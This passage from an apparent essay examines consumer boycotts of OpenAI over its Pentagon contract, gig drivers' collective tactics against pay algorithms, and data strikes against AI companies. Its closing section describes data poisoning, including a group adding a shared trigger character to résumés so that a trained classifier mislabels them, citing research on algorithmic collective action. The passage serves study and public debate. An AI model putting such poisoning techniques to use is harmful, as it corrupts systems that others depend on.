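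The published amendment also left unchanged the clause on weapons, which bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a letter to the defense secretary that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. OpenAI answers that its models run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. It adds that the contract is tied to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the department can't loosen the limits by rewriting its own rules.

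Outsiders cannot check most of this. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's shifting explanations had raised more questions about what it would do for the government. On 5 March, Good Morning America's *OpenAI can't 'make operational decisions' on military's use of tech, CEO says* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the company has no say in how the military uses its technology in operations.

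In May the department announced new agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, for all "lawful operational use", but it has not published the terms. Warren asked in July whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February, so even a senator following the issue closely didn't know whether the protections won in March still applied.

### Who else was putting pressure on OpenAI

QuitGPT's organisers credit pressure from the public and from employees with changing OpenAI's behaviour. The order of events suggests that employees mattered a great deal.

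They had organised before the deal was made. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter backing Anthropic's limits by 27 February. Nearly 900 eventually signed, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the contract. In a message to employees that he later posted publicly, Altman admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

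Journalists and users also criticised the contract that weekend, and Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions on the social network X. The boycott was one part of this reaction, and no available evidence separates its effect from that of the other criticism.

Congress is easier to rule out as a direct cause of the amendment. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) announced her letter to Altman on 23 March, and the Office of Senator Warner (2026) announced a group of senators' letters to AI companies two days later, both about three weeks after OpenAI changed the contract. The letters may have made it harder for OpenAI to backtrack, as may one from Ron Wyden asking AI companies which kinds of surveillance their contracts prohibit (Office of Senator Wyden).

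The Pentagon had its own reasons to agree. It had just cut off Anthropic, and Axios reported that its deal with OpenAI was also at risk unless it addressed concerns about surveillance. A Pentagon official said the new language proved that the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. If the department had no plans for mass surveillance, it gave up little by agreeing.

Brockman's donations followed a similar pattern. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation, and gave $25 million. In October, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that they would not give the rest. This partly met QuitGPT's other demand, but Brockman said only that he had "no plans to donate more at this time", and he didn't promise to stop funding Trump.

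QuitGPT's organisers had campaigned directly against the super PAC. They used Bleeding the Future to assemble a coalition of more than 50 organisations that asked politicians to refuse the super PAC's money. But about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers had also urged their party to reject it, and OpenAI employees had given over $200,000 to a rival super PAC. In June, Brockman wrote to colleagues that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here".

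A boycott can therefore influence a company through its staff, even when it costs the company little money. Employees read the same news as customers, and an AI company that loses experienced researchers and engineers may struggle to replace them. QuitGPT's organisers told Psst.org that "these companies rely on workers". But this influence still depends on labour. If AI systems took over the work of AI researchers, embarrassing the company would no longer put its work at risk.

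Staff pressure can also weaken for more ordinary reasons. In 2018, employees' objections helped persuade Google not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then closed many of the internal mailing lists that employees had used to organise, according to Fortune (2026). When Google made its own classified agreement with the Pentagon in 2026, around a thousand people signed a protest letter, but the agreement went ahead.

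### What a million cancellations would cost

A standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month, so a million cancellations would cost OpenAI $240 million a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue (monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $20 billion in 2025. By the end of November 2026 it was about $50 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal.

| Cancelled $20 plans | Lost revenue per year | As a share of $20 billion | As a share of $50 billion |
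|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (organisers' estimate) | $48 million | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | $240 million | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 4.5 million (every supporter counted) | $1.08 billion | 5.4% | 2.2% |

These figures overstate the damage, because many subscribers would have left anyway. *Competition in Generative AI* (2026), a study led by Mark Egan of Harvard Business School, used card payments by 174 million US consumers to examine who pays for AI (described in Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). The four main providers kept only 20% to 45% of their subscribers each year. If subscribers normally leave at a steady rate, a million people who all cancelled today would otherwise have paid OpenAI only about $120 million to $165 million over the next year.

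OpenAI's Pentagon contract might bring in as much as $200 million. A million cancellations would cost the company $20 million a month, so they would take ten months to match that sum. The 200,000 cancellations that the organisers claimed would take more than four years. OpenAI may also value the contract for the further government work it could lead to, so the boycott would have had to grow a good deal to make dropping the contract worthwhile. Rewriting two clauses, as OpenAI did, cost it much less than dropping the contract would have.

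The organisers also say they reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI was a private company with no daily share price, so this can't be a measured fall. The figure is about 31 times the $48 million in lost subscriptions, and may come from multiplying lost revenue by a ratio that investors use to value fast-growing companies. Investors watch subscriber growth, particularly before a company sells shares to the public, so a visible fall in growth could hurt OpenAI more than the lost fees. But its revenue more than doubled in the months after the boycott began.

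A consumer boycott is also limited by how few people pay for AI. Egan and colleagues found that only 2.9% of US consumers were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, or about 8 million people if that share holds for all American adults. Even if all of them were paying OpenAI $20 a month and all of them quit, OpenAI would lose about $1.9 billion a year, less than 4% of its revenue in late 2026. The card records behind this estimate may miss some subscriptions, such as those bought through an app store, so the true figure could be higher. OpenAI also earns money from customers abroad, businesses and software developers.

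Free users have less to withhold. When they leave, OpenAI loses the chance to show them advertisements, learn from their conversations or sell them a subscription, but it also saves the cost of answering their questions.

Institutions can withhold far more money than individuals. The organisers told Psst.org that one supporter at the University of Edinburgh had gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth over $1 million a year, about as much as 4,200 individual subscriptions. Persuading one purchasing department can therefore cost OpenAI more revenue than persuading thousands of people. Students and staff also have ways to press a university that OpenAI's customers lack with the company.

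### When the alternative is almost as good

The historian Rutger Bregman, who supports QuitGPT, argues that successful boycotts ask people to do something narrow and easy. In The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT*, he compares cancelling a subscription to buying a different brand of coffee. The card data support him on this point. Egan and colleagues found that consumers increasingly treat ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini as close substitutes, and that switching rises when a company releases a major new model.

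Close substitutes largely remove the free-rider problem. Someone who can get an equally good chatbot at the same price loses very little by switching, so she has little reason to leave the boycott to others. Close substitutes also make her threat to leave believable, which is one of the two conditions for a successful protest in Clark and colleagues' model. The second condition, that OpenAI must value her business more than whatever she wants it to give up, is harder to meet.

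Customers who can easily leave ChatGPT may also find it easy to return if a later version is cheaper or clearly better than its rivals. Annual retention was below one half, so many customers were already coming and going. That turnover makes it harder for a company to notice a boycott and for organisers to prove that they caused one.

The larger difficulty is that a customer who left ChatGPT for Gemini over the military contract ended up paying another company with a similar one. QuitGPT had recommended Gemini and Claude alongside several smaller, privacy-focused services. Google, which makes Gemini, was one of the eight companies that agreed in May to supply the Pentagon's classified networks for all lawful operational use.

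Switching can still influence companies, because one that sees a competitor gain customers by refusing a contract has a reason to refuse the next one. Claude's rise in the app rankings publicly rewarded Anthropic's refusal. But the incentive works only if at least one good alternative behaves differently and customers can tell which one it is. Customers mostly can't tell, because the contracts are secret.

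The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that people should stop using generative AI altogether because its developers are taking dangerous risks without public consent. Under such a boycott, no rival would gain from OpenAI's loss. But everyone taking part would have to give up something useful, so the free-rider problem would return in full. It would get worse as people came to depend on AI at work, because those who stopped using it could lose their jobs.

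### Two boycotts with measured effects

Sales data from two earlier American boycotts, against the food company Goya and the beer Bud Light, give a better idea of what boycotts can do. In July 2020 Goya's chief executive praised Trump at the White House, and calls for a boycott spread quickly on social media. The marketing researchers Jura Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found in household purchase records that Goya's sales then rose by 22%, as Trump's supporters bought its products in response. The increase disappeared within three weeks.

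Posts calling for the boycott had far outnumbered posts supporting Goya, so anyone judging by social media would have predicted the opposite. QuitGPT's supporter count has the same weakness, because it includes people who only shared a post.

Bud Light did suffer lasting damage. In April 2023 conservatives began boycotting it over a promotion with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. Sales fell by more than a quarter and stayed low for months, and Bud Light lost its place as the best-selling beer in the United States. Its owner, Anheuser-Busch, put two marketing executives on leave within weeks.

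The difference is partly due to who was angry. Many of Bud Light's regular drinkers were conservatives, so the people calling for the boycott had purchases to withhold. Many of Goya's critics rarely bought its beans. Light beers are also easy to swap, and people often order them in front of friends, who can see whether someone is keeping to the boycott, whereas nobody sees which chatbot a person uses at home.

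Like Bud Light, ChatGPT has close substitutes. But boycotters would have to cancel about 52 million $20 subscriptions to cut OpenAI's revenue by a quarter in late 2026. That is more than six times the estimated number of Americans who pay for any AI service. Unlike a beer brand, which depends almost entirely on its drinkers, OpenAI has many other sources of revenue.

### Apps that tell shoppers what to avoid

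Shoppers in Denmark and Canada have used phone apps to avoid American goods. Typically, a shopper scans the barcode or photographs the packet, and the app looks up the brand, its owner or its country of origin. Some apps use AI to recognise products and suggest alternatives. The apps help because few people know who owns every brand of crisps in a supermarket. QuitGPT didn't face this obstacle, because ChatGPT's maker is well known.

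Such an app helps a shopper avoid goods she already wants to avoid, but she can't withhold more than she was spending on them. Suppose a million households each spend $150 a week on groceries, and 2% of that goes to American products. If the app helped every household avoid all of those products, American companies would lose $3 a week from each, or $156 million a year in total. That is less than OpenAI would lose from a million cancelled subscriptions, and the loss would be spread across many companies.

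Most of those companies couldn't give the shoppers what they wanted, either. A Danish shopper angry about American threats to Greenland, or a Canadian angry about tariffs, has a dispute with the US government. A peanut butter company in Ohio can lobby that government but can't change its policy. If a local factory makes an American brand under licence, some of the loss from a boycott falls on local workers.

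Groceries are also easier to avoid than the American products that matter most to many households and businesses, such as phone operating systems, office software, payment cards and cloud computing. Shoppers can't use a barcode scanner to find out that a hospital stores its records on an American company's servers.

The American campaign Resist and Unsubscribe targets some of those services. Scott Galloway, a business professor and podcaster, launched it in February 2026 against companies he thinks have influence with the president or help immigration enforcement. Its website links to cancellation pages for services from Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others, and recommends a calculator that estimates how much each cancellation would cost a company. The calculator could be more useful than a running total of supporters because it draws attention to the company's losses.

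The site also shows how hard it is to boycott a company while using its apps to organise. It asks supporters to delete Facebook and WhatsApp but not Instagram, which belongs to the same company, because the campaign needs Instagram to reach them. It asks them only to avoid clicking on Instagram's advertisements. QuitGPT also depended on Instagram, where it recruited most of its early supporters. Galloway, partly inspired by QuitGPT, later narrowed his campaign to focus on ChatGPT, which suggests that he too found a single target more effective than a long list.

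### Whose spending counts

A boycott's leverage depends on how much money its participants withhold, and rich people have more to withhold. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the highest-earning 10% of American households accounted for about half of all consumer spending. That would mean the average household in this group spends about nine times as much as the average household outside it. Surveys that ask households what they spend suggest the top group's share is smaller.

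How much a boycott needs rich customers depends on the product. Rich people don't drink nine times as much beer as everyone else, so a boycott of Bud Light can succeed without them. They matter far more to airlines, hotels and carmakers. People with ordinary incomes therefore have the most power over companies that sell cheap products to many people. A $20 chatbot subscription only partly fits that description, because so few people pay for one.

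Automation would weaken consumer boycotts further. If wages fell and profits rose, a growing proportion of spending would come from shareholders in AI companies, who have less reason to boycott them. Workers who lost their wages would have less spending to withhold, unless the state gave them another income.

### When every shopper sees a different price

Shoppers also need to know that they have the same complaint. In *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI*, Sam Levine (2026), of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, illustrates this with a boycott from 1902. A small group of meatpacking companies had raised the price of kosher meat on the Lower East Side from 12 to 18 cents a pound. Fanny Levy and Sarah Edelson went door to door to organise their neighbours. Women picketed butchers' shops and interrupted synagogue services to ask for support. Some 20,000 people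 joined, and within weeks the price had fallen to 14 cents.

Levine then imagines the same women using a grocery delivery app that sets a price for each customer. The company knows what each woman usually buys, where she lives and which other shops are nearby. It may be able to tell that she needs meat before the Sabbath. Each woman sees only her own price, so she can't tell whether her neighbours' prices have gone up too, and the organisers have no single price to put on a leaflet.

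Personalised prices would also let a company respond to a boycott by offering discounts only to the customers most likely to leave. In 1902 the meat companies had to lower the price for the whole neighbourhood, including people who had never joined the boycott. A company that could identify the 20,000 boycotters might win back enough of them at a much lower cost, and the campaign's organisers would be the obvious ones to approach first.

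Software could help shoppers compare prices again. If a few hundred people sent their receipts to a shared database, it could show what each paid for the same item at the same shop on the same day. That would give organisers evidence of a common grievance, and perhaps a common demand, such as one published price for everyone. The comparison would require enough shoppers to buy the same things at about the same time, and a company could make it harder by varying discounts, delivery fees and package sizes as well as prices. Delivery workers whose apps set their pay individually have the same problem, and some have started pooling their records.

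## Delivery and ride-hail workers against pay algorithms

Companies such as Uber and DoorDash run apps that match customers with drivers, who earn a fee for each trip or delivery. Software decides which driver is offered each job and how much it pays. Drivers can usually withhold their labour by turning down individual offers. But this hurts the company only if most other drivers nearby also refuse, and each driver sees only their own offers.

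### How pay became personal

Uber used to pay its British drivers by time and distance, and kept a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. The formula was the same for every driver, and when passengers paid more, drivers earned more. In February 2023 Uber began introducing "dynamic pricing" in London. The fare and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, depending on the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber has not disclosed. Its chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on each driver's past behaviour.

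Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid and barred them from asking. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to drivers' pay, using UK data protection law, which lets people demand a copy of the records a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, requested the records of 258 drivers who volunteered. The researchers analysed more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

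How much drivers lost depends on what counts as work. Uber counts only the time drivers spend driving to passengers and carrying them. A British employment tribunal also counted time spent logged in and waiting for a job. On the tribunal's definition, average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel and insurance. On Uber's definition, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91. These figures imply that the share of logged-in time drivers spent on jobs fell from about 60% to about 53%, so most of the loss came from longer waits.

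Uber's average share of fares stayed at about 25%, consistent with its claim that its share remained stable, but the median rose to 29%. Uber took more than half of some fares and lost money on others. Its share was highest on expensive trips, so the amount it kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. One driver told the researchers that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32.

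Of the 114 drivers with records for both the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before. A driver who compares earnings with only one colleague might therefore conclude that nothing is wrong, or that she has been choosing the wrong hours.

Drivers' experience also became less useful for predicting pay. The researchers trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 features, such as its distance and the time of day. A model trained on trips from 2021 predicted 2022 pay well, but one trained on 2022 trips did far worse on 2023 than guessing the average. A model trained on 2023 then did well on 2024, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern if Uber doesn't change it again. But a model trained on 2017 also predicted 2023 pay fairly well, so the 2022 model's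 failure may be partly due to a fault in the models.

The volunteers were a small fraction of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and people with complaints may have been more likely to sign up. The study also can't separate the effects of dynamic pricing from those of other changes, such as recruitment. Drivers complained that Uber had recruited thousands of new drivers, who cost it almost nothing while they wait for work.

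*You Can't Pick Up a Phone and Talk To Someone* (Walker, Fleming and Berti, 2021), a study of Uber drivers in Australia, concludes that management by algorithm helps explain why gig workers so rarely resist together. But *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta et al., 2026) points out that a platform's rules can also give workers ways to act. DoorDash drivers thought they had found one in how the company handled refused orders.

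### Refusing orders below $7

In 2019 two DoorDash drivers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started #DeclineNow, a campaign that asked other drivers to refuse any delivery that paid less than $7. Drivers pay for their own fuel and repairs, and the labour group Working Washington calculated in 2020 that nearly a third of DoorDash orders lost drivers money after basic expenses.

The organisers had noticed that when a driver refused an order, DoorDash raised the pay slightly, often by 25 cents, and offered it to another driver. Repeated refusals could therefore raise the pay further, but the increase went to whoever eventually accepted the order, and the drivers who had refused it earned nothing from it.

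*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the tactic. One order arrives each minute, and the platform offers it to a random waiting driver for $4. Campaign members refuse anything below $7, while other drivers accept any offer. After each refusal, the platform adds 25 cents and again picks a waiting driver at random, possibly the same one. A delivery takes 30 minutes and costs the driver $3.60 in fuel and wear.

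Raising the price from $4 to $7 takes 12 refusals, and a member must then receive the $7 offer. So a member gets the order only if the platform offers it to members 13 times in a row. If members make up a share *q* of the waiting drivers, the probability of this is *q*¹³, which is small unless nearly everyone waiting is a member.

Suppose ten drivers are waiting when an order arrives. The model's formulas give each driver these expected earnings from that order, after costs:

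| Members among the ten | Chance that a member gets the order | Each member expects | Each other driver expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 4 cents |
| 5 | 0.01% | almost nothing | 13 cents |
| 8 | 5.5% | 2 cents | 57 cents |
| 9 | 25% | 10 cents | $1.15 |
| 10 | 100% | 34 cents | – |

If all ten drivers refuse low offers, each can expect more than eight times what they would get without a campaign. But any one of them could expect even more, $1.15, by leaving the campaign and accepting any price while the other nine hold out. If a second driver also left, the remaining eight would be worse off than if the campaign had never started.

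The table covers a single order, but a driver who accepts a low-paying order is then busy for half an hour, so members face less competition for the next few orders. Sigg and colleagues also simulated this and found that the result depends mainly on how many drivers are online. Because each delivery takes 30 minutes and an order arrives every minute, 30 drivers can handle all the work.

With 30 drivers or fewer, a driver who becomes available has no competition. A member can refuse the same order 12 times and then accept it at $7, earning $6 an hour more than a driver who accepts the first offer. Other drivers gain nothing from her refusals, so there is no free-rider problem.

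If 60 drivers are online and half join the campaign, the other 30 could deliver nearly every order, leaving little work for members. But joining pays more than staying out if there are few spare drivers and most drivers have joined. As the number of spare drivers grows, members' earnings fall faster than non-members'.

The average driver always gains in this model, because every refusal makes the platform pay somebody more. That result relies on the assumptions that the platform keeps raising its offer and never penalises anyone for refusing, and that customers never cancel.

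Sigg and colleagues also tested a version in which the platform offers each order to only ten nearby drivers. Drivers then needed a smaller group to benefit from joining than when the platform chose from everyone waiting. A campaign might therefore do better by recruiting in one neighbourhood than by recruiting the same number of drivers across a city.

They suggest that members could also reduce the number of spare drivers by working in shifts. Suppose 60 of 100 drivers join and divide themselves among four six-hour shifts. Only 15 members would work at a time, alongside the other 40 drivers, so 55 people would compete for orders instead of 100. But members would make up 27% of those working, down from 60%. In the simulations, shifts helped only when a large enough share of drivers had joined. Shifts also require much more coordination than refusing orders, and the platform could fill the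 gaps by recruiting more drivers.

### What happens when drivers try it

Sigg and colleagues report a test that drivers in a Facebook group ran themselves. Drivers who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before expenses, while those who refused low-paying orders earned $21.15. This suggests that being selective can increase a driver's earnings, but it doesn't show that the campaign raised anyone's pay, because a driver who waits for better orders can earn more even if nobody else joins in.

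James Farrar, who founded Worker Info Exchange, had a similar experience with the delivery company Deliveroo. He refused one job for 90 minutes and watched the offer rise from £6.04 to £9.20. In the Uber records, however, drivers whose hourly pay held up after dynamic pricing tended to accept a slightly larger share of the trips they were offered.

A platform can also change the rules that make the tactic work. If it knows which drivers usually accept low offers, it can send low-paying orders to them first and never have to raise the price. Personalised pay makes this easy. Drivers already suspect something similar. One told Binns and colleagues that after rejecting two trips he wondered whether the system was ignoring him, and felt he had better accept the next one.

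Other groups have tried to create a shortage of drivers directly. Uber drivers in several places have logged out of the app together, waited for the shortage to trigger higher "surge" fares, and then logged back in. This needs fewer people than a citywide strike, but any driver who stays online can take the higher fares first.

A surplus of drivers can also defeat a conventional strike. Indian delivery workers called a strike across several cities for New Year's Eve 2025, when food orders are high, but it caused only brief disruption. In Business Today's *Scale doesn't excuse shifting all risk to workers* (2026), the management researcher Anjana Karumathil blamed an oversupply of workers and their division into groups with different aims.

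Delivery and ride-hail companies can't move food or passengers without drivers, but they depend very little on any one driver or even a few hundred. Drivers are therefore like the ten workers before automation and have much to gain from acting together, but the companies can sign up new drivers faster than a campaign can recruit them.

### Pooling the evidence

Workers have had more success using software to find out what is happening to them. Some of the earliest attempts came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks, often for a few cents each. On Turkopticon, workers rate the people and companies that post the tasks, so others can avoid those who pay badly. Dynamo, which researchers built with Turk workers in 2014, went further by letting members propose campaigns and vote on them. Its members wrote guidelines for academics who hire Turk workers and organised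 a letter-writing campaign to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive.

Dynamo lost momentum. In *We Are Dynamo* (2015), Niloufar Salehi and colleagues reported that discussions tended to stall or turn into arguments unless somebody kept pushing them towards a decision. The software made it easy to suggest a campaign, but running one still took patient, mostly unpaid work. Workers didn't withhold labour in either campaign, so Amazon could ignore the letters with little consequence.

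Later tools collected records that workers could use in a dispute. In 2020, workers at the American grocery delivery company Shipt faced a new pay formula that they couldn't see. Researchers and workers' groups built the Shipt Calculator, which let workers share pay records and compare totals. The pooled data showed that the change had affected workers differently, which no individual could have learned from her own receipts. The data gave organisers evidence for their complaints, but Shipt had no duty to act on it.

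The FairFare tool estimates the share of a passenger's fare that a ride-hail company keeps. Its developers worked with a drivers' union in Colorado, where 45 drivers contributed data on more than 76,000 trips. That is too few drivers to establish a statewide average, but their data can show legislators that a problem exists. Binns and colleagues credit FairFare with influencing a 2024 Colorado law that requires companies to disclose fares to drivers. The union could use the tool to win something from the legislature that it couldn't win from Uber directly.

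Ride-hail companies call it "deactivation" when they lock drivers out of their accounts. For a full-time driver this amounts to being fired, sometimes by an automated system and without a clear reason. Washington state lets drivers appeal and recover lost pay, but someone has to work out how much they would have earned. Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built FareShare, a tool for the state's largest ride-hail union that collects a driver's trip records and produces a report for the appeal.

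Before FareShare, union staff spent about 25 minutes gathering each driver's earnings from screenshots and another two or three hours preparing the report. The tool could cut the total to less than five minutes. It also let the union's lawyers check the figures companies supplied. In a three-month trial, 178 people signed up. Security warnings from the ride-hail apps scared off some drivers, and the tool sometimes failed to update drivers' records.

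Sign-ups don't show how much money drivers recovered. Still, the tool addresses a need, because an earlier study in Washington found that companies reversed 80% of the deactivations drivers appealed. Drivers with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure doesn't mean 80% of all deactivations are mistakes.

These projects also need an organisation to manage the data and decide how to use it. Driver's Seat, a cooperative whose app let drivers track their earnings, is now part of the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, according to *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (2024). Binns and colleagues warn other researchers that obtaining records on this scale took Worker Info Exchange years, and that it often had to complain to regulators or hire lawyers before companies responded.

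### Turning evidence into obligations

American states and cities have passed several laws that give drivers something to enforce. Rao and colleagues summarise the main ones:

| Place and year | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| New York City, 2018 | Minimum pay based on miles, minutes and how much of their time drivers spend with passengers |
| Washington state (HB 2076), 2022 | Notice of deactivations, a right to appeal and back pay |
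| Colorado (SB24-075), 2024 | Disclosure of fares and driver pay, and procedures for appealing deactivations |
| Minnesota, 2024 | At least $1.28 per mile and $0.31 per minute |

Minnesota's rule guarantees a driver $13.88 for a six-mile trip that takes 20 minutes. The company can still vary pay above that minimum, but it can't use a driver's history of accepting low offers to pay her less.

Washington's law builds on an earlier one in Seattle. A panel that includes a neutral third party can order a company to pay a driver for a wrongful deactivation, based on her average daily earnings over the previous 12 weeks. If the company neither supplies records of her earnings nor accepts her own, the panel can use a fixed rate of $200 a day. A company that withholds the data can therefore end up paying more. For example, a driver who earned $9,000 in those 12 weeks and then lost her account for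 30 days would receive about $3,200 before interest based on her own records, but $6,000 at the fixed rate.

New York City's formula deals with the problem that defeated #DeclineNow in the model. Suppose the rate for driving time is 30 cents a minute, so a 20-minute trip would pay $6. If drivers spend only half of their working time with passengers, the formula divides the $6 by 0.5 and the trip pays $12. The company therefore pays more when it keeps too many drivers waiting. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Uber and Lyft had responded by locking drivers out of their apps during quiet periods. The lockouts reduced the number of spare drivers, but the locked-out drivers lost the chance to work.

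In 2023, New York's attorney general secured $328 million from Uber and Lyft for money the companies had taken from drivers' earnings. No campaign of refusing orders has won a comparable sum, although organised drivers helped bring such complaints to officials' attention.

Drivers in some states can now bargain collectively as well. This matters because American companies usually treat them as independent contractors, who have no right to bargain under federal labour law. Antitrust law may treat it as price-fixing if independent contractors agree not to work below a certain price. Massachusetts voters approved a law in November 2024 that lets ride-hail drivers form unions and negotiate under state supervision, and California passed a similar law in October 2025.

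In Massachusetts a union can represent all drivers in the industry once 25% of active drivers have signed up, but in the model of #DeclineNow even nine out of ten waiting drivers may not be enough. Non-members still benefit from a negotiated minimum without helping to organise, but it covers them too, so the company can't avoid it by sending low-paid jobs to drivers who would otherwise undercut the rest.

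The legal scholars Kate Andrias and Benjamin Sachs make a broader argument for such laws in *Constructing Countervailing Power* (2021). They want the law to help poor and working-class people build lasting organisations that can stand up to wealthy interests, as labour law once helped American workers build unions. They would give tenants, debtors and other groups an explicit right to organise, steady funding, and places to meet without the other side watching. The law would also protect members from retaliation and let them bargain and protest.

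Washington's appeals system shows how this might work. The law gives a drivers' organisation an official role in appeals, funded by a small charge on each trip. Drivers who have lost their accounts have a good reason to contact the union, which can then recruit them for other campaigns. FareShare makes the union better at helping them. Even drivers who would never strike may become members if the union has helped them recover a month's pay.

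People need political power to pass these laws, and companies can use the same process. In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and their allies spent more than $200 million on a successful California ballot measure that kept drivers classed as independent contractors. Olson would have expected the few firms to win, but the later laws in Massachusetts and California suggest that the firms' advantage isn't decisive, at least while drivers have allies in established unions and their votes still count.

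### When cars drive themselves

Driverless cars would remove most of the leverage behind these gains. In the #DeclineNow model, if ten waiting drivers all refuse to work for less than $7, the price is certain to reach $7. If one driverless car that accepts any order joins them, the chance that a driver gets the order at $7 falls to 29%. With five such cars, it falls to about half of one percent. A real company would probably lower the chance further by offering cheap orders to the cars first.

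A company with a driverless fleet would have a permanent supply of spare labour that no organiser could recruit. At first, it might not own enough cars for Friday nights or be able to use them in snow, so drivers could keep some power at the times and places where the cars fell short. But a driver needed for only ten hours a week has less labour to withhold than one needed all the time, and may have to find other work.

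The laws would still apply to the remaining drivers, though they would cover fewer people each year. A minimum rate per mile does nothing for a driver who gets no trips, and it might encourage a company to automate sooner. Washington's appeals process protects drivers from losing their accounts unfairly, but it doesn't oblige a company to keep offering them work after it has bought self-driving cars. Pooled pay records could show how quickly drivers were losing trips, but evidence of falling demand for their work is a weak bargaining tool on its own.

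Drivers could also own the service. *OpenCourier* (2025) proposes an open technical standard for delivery platforms owned by their communities. Such platforms could give drivers a better alternative today if DoorDash cut their pay. They would help drivers less after automation unless the community also owned the vehicles, since customers would have to pay extra for a human driver.

Drivers therefore have more to gain from bargaining before driverless cars arrive in large numbers. A union with the right to negotiate could ask for severance pay, retraining or a share of the revenue from driverless trips, and could try to get those terms into law. Governments could also attach conditions to the permission companies need to run driverless cars on public roads. Such laws or conditions would give drivers a claim that doesn't depend on anyone needing them to drive, although they would need enough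 political support to keep it.

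## Bargaining over the data that AI systems learn from

People who lost their jobs to AI would still produce data that companies rely on to train AI systems. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) argues that this dependence gives the public power over technology companies. The paper describes three ways to use that power: withholding or deleting data (a *data strike*), supplying misleading data (*data poisoning*), and giving data to a competitor.

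All three have happened on a small scale. Reddit moderators have shut down their communities in protest, and in 2015 many unhappy users moved to rival sites. Campaigners also manipulated Google so that searches for the name of Rick Santorum, a former US senator, returned sexually explicit results.

### What a data strike would cost a company

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products to customers. Strikers deleted their history but kept using the service as guests, while boycotters left. People who depend on a service's low prices can therefore strike without giving it up. The simulated strikes made recommendations worse for everyone because the system had less data to learn from. A moderately large strike reduced accuracy to the level of the best systems of 1999.

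Quartz reported that a strike on this scale against Netflix would need about 30% of its subscribers, or 55 million people. That is five times the number of signatures General Strike US is seeking. The simulation measured accuracy, not lost sales, which researchers outside a company can't see. Strikers who keep paying for their subscriptions may cost Netflix very little.

Small strikes achieve little because extra training data has diminishing returns. Suppose a model's error rises by 7% whenever its developer loses half of its data, and everyone contributes equally:

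| Share of contributors who withdraw their data | Rise in the model's error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 25% |

The 7% is only an assumption, but contributors have more leverage bargaining together under any curve of this shape. If 900,000 of a million contributors bargained one at a time, the losses they could threaten would add up to a 9% rise in error, compared with 25% if they bargained together. They are in a similar position to the ten workers before automation, when the firm could replace any one of them with the other nine.

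Diminishing returns also explain why helping a competitor can work better than a strike. If 9% of the contributors withdrew their data from the market leader, its error would rise by about 1%. If they gave the same data to a rival that had only 1% as much data as the leader, the rival's error would fall by about 20%. They could do this without giving up the leader's service. But Vincent and colleagues point out in *Data Leverage* that a better model may not be enough for the rival to compete, because it may still lack money and customers may find it hard to switch.

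### Changing data instead of withholding it

More recent research focuses on *algorithmic collective action*, in which members of a group jointly change their behaviour or data to alter what an algorithm does. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large such a group has to be.

Take a job site whose software reads résumés and labels each applicant with a skill. The members of a group all add the same unusual character to their résumés and list themselves as software developers. If the site trains its software on these résumés, the software may learn to label anyone who uses that character as a software developer. Hardt and colleagues prove that the group's success is at least:

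S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ − ε / (1 − ε)

- S(α) is the group's success rate: the probability that a randomly chosen applicant would get the label "software developer" after adding the character.
- α is the group's share of all the applicants in the training data.
- ξ is the largest share of ordinary résumés that already contain the character.
- Δ measures how strongly ordinary résumés with that character point to a different label. It is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely label and the probability of the label the group wants, and is at most 1.
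- ε measures how far the software falls short of the best possible fit to its training data. It is 0 for a perfect fit.

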